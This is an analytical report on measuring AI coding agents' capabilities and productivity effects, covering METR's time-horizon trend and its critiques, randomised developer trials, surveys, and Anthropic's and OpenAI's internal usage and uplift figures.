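Short tasks dominated METR's original suite. *How to game the METR plot* objects that important estimates depended on only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that were one to two hours long, but its estimated 50% time horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours. With so few tasks, a company that trained its model on similar problems could raise the model's estimated time horizon a lot without improving its performance as much on other tasks.

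METR has largely accepted the complaint about long tasks. It expanded its task suite in January 2026 partly in response, but METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that it needed even longer tasks, because those behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The tasks added in November address this. However, paying several engineers to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, so the longest tasks are the most likely to have estimated completion times instead of measured ones. Cotra had already noted this weakness in the older suite.

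Errors in the recorded human times tend to flatten the fitted curve, which makes the best models' 50% time horizons too long and their 80% time horizons too short. For example, if METR records a four-hour task as taking one hour, a model that fails it appears to have failed an easy task. One approach that METR (2026) tried in March suggested cutting the best models' 50% figures by about 30% and raising their 80% figures by about 20%. METR was very unsure of both numbers and could not rule out a cut to the 50% figures of anywhere from zero to 60%. If both corrections are right, some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from measurement error rather than the agents' unreliability.

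These errors would create a false trend only if they grew or shrank over time. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the time horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 if all the recorded times were wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. At the faster growth rate, that would shift the estimated date when agents can do month-long tasks by only about four months.

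METR's figures also leave out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. When ErnestScribbler counted them, time horizons rose by 28–47%. METR may also have had stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, their quick times would lead METR to underestimate the length of those tasks and the newest models' rate of progress. METR has not published the data needed to test this.

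Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

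GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes, so its successors had to cross this range. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could be due to how easy the range was to cross. That can't explain the growth from one hour to 16 hours, because the relationship is close to a straight line there. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

### New staff and tidy tasks

METR times people who have never seen the project before. An engineer who has worked on a program for years may need a fraction of the time, so a 16-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can replace two days of that engineer's work. METR itself recommends treating its times as those of a new employee or freelancer. If the experienced engineer is three times as fast, the 16 hours correspond to about five hours of their work. At the current rate of progress, agents would make up this threefold difference in less than six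 months, provided they could pick up the same knowledge of the project.

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from real projects. The tasks have clear instructions, are self-contained, and mostly have results that a program can check. Real projects involve vague requests, other people and changing goals, and much of the skill lies in deciding what would count as a good result. METR's original paper scored tasks for this sort of messiness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that paper exceeded a 30% success rate on the messiest half of the tasks lasting a minute or longer, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

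METR replies that the trend was similar on messier tasks, even though success rates were lower. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields and again found exponential growth, though from very different starting levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that agents are improving quickly, but it is weak support for using the 16 hours to measure what they can do in an ordinary job, which METR itself warns against.

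Automatic checks can also pass work that people would reject. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, agents fix real faults in public software projects, and automated tests check each repair. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' repairs that passed. A repair can pass the tests and still be badly written or cause problems elsewhere in the software. A person therefore has to read the agents' work. METR adds that the agents had no human feedback, so some of the rejected repairs might have been acceptable after revision.

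In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests.

However, agents have completed some projects far longer than their measured time horizons. By February 2026 they had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run), work that would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but exceeded most people's expectations. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, and an agent building a compiler can test it on thousands of existing programs. The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to whether an agent will succeed. How easily the agent can check its progress also seems to matter a great deal.

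### Tests of judgement and research taste

AI research includes a lot of work that no program can score, and METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the evaluations and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

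The models had still improved somewhat. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Evidently, an evaluation could clear the bar and still not be worth using. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Grading takes experts' time and they can disagree, so there will never be as many data points as there are for code.

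*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share human experts' preferences by having the models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. It used only pairs on which experienced researchers held strong opinions after a chance to discuss their disagreements. People agree with one another on an estimated 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's advantage over guessing is about two standard errors, while its distance from the human level is larger.

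In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models' broad directions resembled the researchers', but their specific approaches were much less similar. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model would lose marks for an excellent idea that nobody else had. A low score is therefore better evidence that a model's ideas differ from researchers' ideas than that they are worse.

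*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, avoids this problem by measuring results. It tests 20 models on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code, so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first.

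Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts on these problems, though perhaps not by much. If that advantage held throughout a company's research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. In the earlier example with equal weights for labour and computing power, algorithms would improve about 1.5 times as fast, which is a bigger gain than they would get from coding ten times as fast.

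The trend in TasteVal depends on the measure. The best models' advantage in computing saved has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their advantage in final score has doubled every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Both can be true because scores often rise quickly at the start of a project and then level off, so a model that does only slightly better may reach the expert's final score in half the time. Computing saved is the relevant measure when chips are scarce and the goal is to reach a known level sooner. The final-score trend is more informative about discoveries that people would not have reached at all.

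TasteVal gives every model its research problem, so it tests how well models design and interpret experiments, not how well they choose what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested the two skills separately by comparing models' research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. If AI research is similar, agents are now ready to take over much of the experimental design that took up 12 hours of the example researcher's week, but people still need to choose the projects.

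## Experiments on whether coding agents make developers faster

An agent that can complete a two-hour task doesn't necessarily save a developer two hours. The developer has to describe the task, wait for the agent, check its code and sometimes redo the work. The most reliable way to measure the net effect is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which developers work with AI, or which tasks they use it for, so nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

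### METR's 2025 trial

Early experiments reported large gains from AI assistants. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which developers wrote a very basic web server 55.8% faster, and field experiments at three large companies in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks. Neither result translates easily to ordinary work, because the laboratory task was small and developers can complete more tasks just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

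*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that avoids both problems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

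On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%. The tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

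In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it, which may help explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. The trial was too small to establish how much each one contributed.

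The 19% figure is a poor guide to how agents affect developers' speed now. It comes from a test of early-2025 tools, which could complete only much shorter tasks than today's agents. Even in early 2025, the effect may have been different in other settings, such as small new projects or unfamiliar code. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that results vary between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a repeat with the same tools could have given any result from a 55% decrease in the time taken to a 193% increase.

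### Felt speed and measured speed

The trial's more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before the trial, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, although it had made them slower. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

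The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect), but they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it. Developers do each task only once, so after using AI they can only guess how long the task would have taken by hand. Some also found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster.

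Anyone who reports their own uplift makes the same guess, including AI company staff surveyed by their employers. In the trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but developers believed it had taken 80. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when they were working at 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size could make a small slowdown look like a speed-up, but it couldn't account for most of a fivefold speed-up. The factor comes from only 16 people, and it may be larger or smaller for people who use today's agents.

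### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random whether AI was allowed on each one. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

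| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR considers them unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 (METR, 2026), which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

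Trials underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, cutting the total from 100 hours to 69, or by 31%. But the developer dreads spending 10 hours on something an agent could do in two, so submits only the first seven tasks. The trial then correctly finds that AI cuts the time for those tasks by 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct the bias, because the tasks AI would speed up most are missing from both groups.

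The same effect occurs if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to take part at all, or if developers abandon tasks after the coin flip because they would take longest by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit for these developers.

It is hard to tell how far these estimates fall below the true speed-up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for larger gains in the data METR did collect. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. Developers correctly predicted which tasks AI would speed up more, but the gains were small even on those tasks. The true average could be much higher only if the tasks developers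 held back were very different from the ones they submitted.

Recorded times had also become less reliable. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else while waiting might count the whole wait or none of it, so the recorded time could be too long or too short. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

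### What technical workers reported in 2026

With the trial compromised, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, published in May 2026. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected the multiplier to rise to 2.5 in March 2027. Other versions of the question for March 2026 gave medians as low as 1.4.

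When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median answer was 3. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would take 30 times as long to build by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, which is a speed-up of 3.9. But if the website isn't very useful, the researcher's work is only slightly more valuable. METR therefore distinguishes three measures in *Task Substitution and Uplift*: uplift on the tasks people would have done without AI, uplift on the tasks they choose with it, and the change in value.

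METR has several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had learned to distrust their impressions. Seven respondents gave a figure of 10 or more on at least two measures of value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may over-represent people with strong views about AI.

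Another reason for caution is that respondents recalled a gain for March 2025, when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the trial's developers were working on projects they knew unusually well. If respondents overstated the March 2026 multiplier by a factor of 1.5, as the trial's developers did, the true multiplier would be about 1.3 instead of 2.

People can also leave lost time out of their answers. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) points out that asking people how many hours their own agent has saved misses the time they spend dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material. When its respondents described what had lost them time, 49% of the substantive answers mentioned wrong or poor output and 18% mentioned checking it.

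### Newer experiments and company data

The newest controlled study avoids the problem of refusal by giving everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast, a large improvement for four months. However, the task suits agents unusually well because a program's running time is easy to measure, and the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

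*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found almost no difference between models in everyday work. In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub, where developers propose changes as "pull requests" that are merged into the project if acceptable. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers who moved to newer models in other months merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

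But the share of pull requests merged had little room to rise, because these developers were already getting 93% of theirs merged before Fable 5 came out. In a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. A better model might also help people make more ambitious changes, which would leave the weekly count the same. Hua's result is good evidence that a higher benchmark score doesn't automatically lead to more merged changes, but weak evidence against the gain in METR's pilot.

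Engineers at Microsoft merged more code when they used agents. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They used data from engineers who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade over four months. The engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those.

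The engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, and those who expected a busy spring may have been more eager to adopt one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested their method by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no false gain. A long-standing difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a difference that began in January might. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI gained 25%, compared with 11% for those who used only Claude Code. This is poor evidence about which tool is better, because nobody assigned the tools at random and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

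Coding agents can increase the amount of merged code more than the amount of finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers' coding activity rose by up to 180%, but they released only 30% more software, and app downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

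Amdahl's law predicts results like these when AI speeds up coding more than the work around it. The results also suggest that most companies have seen far less than the tenfold coding speed-up assumed in the earlier example. If AI researchers' entire output rose by Microsoft's 24%, overall AI progress in that example would be only about 6% faster. AI companies may gain more because they have the newest models and because much research code needs less review than commercial software.

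Agents can also leave their users with code they don't understand. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built a small browser game faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot group. Measuring only the first task would therefore overstate the agent's benefit if people later have to maintain the code themselves, though less so if the agent maintains it too.

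### What a decisive trial would need

To settle whether coding agents make developers faster, a trial would have to take its tasks from work that needs doing anyway, such as a company's list of planned changes, so that participants couldn't withhold any. Participants would have to finish every task, with or without AI. The trial would count reviewers' time as well as developers', and people who didn't know which work had involved AI would judge its quality. To inform estimates of AI timelines, the trial would also need participants who do AI research with current agents and a fixed supply of chips.

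The main obstacle is getting developers to work without AI. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. At $150 an hour, such a task costs $300 with AI and $3,000 without it. As agents improve, working without them becomes more expensive, and the developers who benefit most become more likely to refuse. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't remove this bias. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but make them even less willing to join.

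An employer could require its staff to take part, but an AI company that did this would lose some of its researchers' output while racing its competitors. Compulsion might also bias the result the other way, making AI look more helpful than it is, because developers who have relied on agents for a year may be out of practice or resentful when they have to write code by hand.

A cheaper option is to drop the group without AI. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a set of tasks would take people without AI, then timing engineers who do them with the latest agent. It puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per model for 50 one-hour tasks, and perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as AI research. But if a task that would take 40 hours without AI is estimated at 80 hours, the measured uplift doubles. METR's comparison of two models needs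 no such estimate, and researchers could repeat it with each new release to track how quickly uplift is growing. To calculate the total uplift, they would still need at least one reliable comparison with people working without AI.

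## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own use of coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have data on the people who matter most to AI timelines, their own staff, who use the newest agents to build the newest models. Both companies publish figures on how much staff use agents, how often the agents succeed and how much they seem to help. None of these figures comes from a trial with a control group. The companies also choose what to release, and often use their own models to grade the results.

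### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared. The company's stock-market filing of October 2026 gives the share for September as over 90%. Some of the rise between May and September may come from a change in how the lines were counted, because Anthropic's leaders had already quoted 90% or more for a broader count that included scripts and experimental code.

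The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much time it saves. If an engineer used to type 100 lines a day and now has Claude write them, Claude's share rises from 0% to 100%, even if checking the lines takes as long as typing them did.

The amount of code per engineer is more informative. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. According to the October filing, it was more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter. That is a 5.6-fold rise in one quarter, after a 1.4-fold rise in the previous one. Either Anthropic changed what it counts, or its agents began to produce much more code.

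Together, the two measures suggest that 80% underestimates Claude's share. If engineers had written the other 20% by hand, they would have been typing 1.6 times as much code as in 2024 (a fifth of the eightfold total), which is hard to believe. Anthropic says its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and that the remainder includes code that other software generates automatically.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

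METR (2026) considers the eightfold figure difficult to translate into research productivity. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, attempted the translation in a personal analysis with which some colleagues disagree. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas form, with code and all other research work as the two inputs:

researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

*M* is the growth in code output, and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa assumes that *β* is one half and that only coding has become faster. Eight times as much code then implies an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

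The Cobb-Douglas form sets the elasticity of substitution at 1. Kwa also tried other values, and the answer hardly changed.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding when coding gets faster. They could then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which frees up a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same output. These two effects nearly cancel out.

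The eightfold increase in code also rules out the strictest version of Amdahl's law, which assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. Under that assumption, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Anthropic's staff must be writing code that they would previously have gone without.

The estimate is insensitive to the elasticity only because the increase in code happens to be eightfold. With the later figure of 45, Kwa's formulas give an uplift of 6.7 in the middle case and a range of 3.7 to 12 across the same elasticities. The estimate is also sensitive to *β*. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding, eight times as much code implies an uplift of exactly 2, and any smaller share implies less. Anthropic could help settle both questions by publishing how its staff divide their time. *Measuring AI R&D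 Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies track this alongside staff surveys and other measures, since each has different weaknesses.

### Whether the extra code is worth much

Agents probably speed up throwaway scripts more than code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa allows for this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, which lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66.

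AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that the effect is much larger, because most of the growth came after AI was already writing the majority of Anthropic's code, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced.

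The most serious objection is that staff now produce a lot of code that barely helps their research. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a web page that displays how the tasks in a project depend on one another. If a researcher sensibly spends an hour getting an agent to build something that would take 25 hours by hand, the result is worth at least an hour of ordinary work, but it could be worth only a twenty-fifth of what its line count suggests.

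In the Cobb-Douglas version, the uplift exceeds 2 only if the amount of useful code has more than quadrupled. For every line that an engineer merged in 2024, there are now seven extra lines, which together must be worth more than three of the 2024 lines. On average, an extra line must therefore be worth more than about 43% as much as a 2024 line. With 45 times as much code, the threshold would be about 7%.

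One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value such work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but Anthropic had not previously thought them worth four years of a person's time.

Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. This seems reasonable for mid-2026, though a modest combination of wordier code, low-value code and a smaller *β* would be enough to bring the uplift somewhat below 2. If agents also made the rest of a researcher's job 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's figure of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

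### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times. In its February 2026 risk report, it used one survey to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had taken part and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

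METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A survey only about whether the model can replace a researcher would not detect such a speedup.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the next major model, Mythos Preview, and four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. If the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share of all its researchers who held this view could be from about 6% to 48%.

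The poll of March 2026 was larger, with 130 people from Anthropic's research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced four times as much output as they would without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt questions what that number means. The strongest interpretation is that Anthropic would be just as well off if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A much weaker one is that the previous week's work, including anything people did only because an agent made it easy, would have taken four times as long without AI.

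Greenblatt guessed that the uplift in the strongest sense was about 1.55, and about 1.75 for research engineering alone. If the true value had been 4, Greenblatt's median time until an Automated Coder would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years, mostly because existing models would have been far more capable than they appeared.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift observed. Greenblatt calculates that it would take about 5, and the earlier example with equal weights gives 9. Either Anthropic believes that faster staff contribute much less to progress than outside forecasters think they do, or it didn't regard the fourfold figure as a real measure of labour productivity.

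*When AI builds itself* later cleared up part of this by giving the sample size and explaining that respondents were asked to consider the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That excludes some of the extra work people take on only because AI makes it easy. If staff overestimated their speed by as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift was about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate from the code.

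In a survey for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each person with agents does the work of 1.67 people. The answer about computing power implies an uplift factor of 1.43, if labour and computing power have equal weights.

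These trade-offs are hypothetical, but they make people compare agents with something whose value they know. The answers may understate the total benefit if researchers imagined going back to older agents instead of having none. Even so, OpenAI's researchers had much better agents by autumn than Anthropic's had in March, and their answers imply far less than a fourfold uplift.

The table converts these estimates into overall AI progress in two ways. The first uses the equal weights from the earlier example. The second follows Greenblatt, who gives labour a weight of 0.55 in research and assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

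| Source of the estimate | Research labour | Overall progress, equal weights | Overall progress, Greenblatt's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55× | 1.12× | 1.18× |
| OpenAI researchers, headcount answer | 1.67× | 1.15× | 1.22× |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.29× | 1.44× |
| Anthropic's March poll | 4× | 1.50× | 1.76× |

All of these are lower than the twofold increase in pace that METR later estimated from inside Anthropic, although METR's interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

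### How often Claude succeeds

Anthropic also has Claude judge whether real Claude Code sessions succeeded. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what a solution looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

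A rise of 50 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but some of it may reflect engineers learning which problems to give an agent and how to describe them. A Claude judge may also overlook the kinds of mistakes that Claude makes.

Anthropic has a research test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would speed up as much.

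In another experiment, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Both experiments show that agents do well when they can measure their own progress.

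### Whether Claude chooses better research directions

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, but it used a deliberately skewed sample. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and found 129. It showed Claude only the work up to each detour and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the first Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

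Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time. If these rates applied to every decision and one in ten of researchers' decisions was a detour, Claude would make the better choice about 24% of the time. It would do so more than half the time only if over two thirds of their decisions were detours.

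The test is still useful for comparing models, because each is tested on the same 129 moments. Opus 4.5 won 51% of them and Mythos Preview won 64%, so the models improved in five months. Claude could also save researchers time by giving a second opinion, if they could tell which of its objections to take seriously.

### The estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

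*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. No task reached the top level, where AI works with no human involvement. At the next level down, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

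A jump from under 1% to 26% can exaggerate the underlying change, because a task counts only once Claude leads it instead of collaborating on it. If Claude did slightly more of many tasks, just enough to count as leading them, the percentage would rise sharply while the time saved rose only a little. Under Amdahl's law, removing all the human time from 26% of the work would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people still lead with Claude's help.

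### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) measures usage in more detail. It reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of their own. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than the staff. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. By October, the median had risen to $2,400 a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $23,000.

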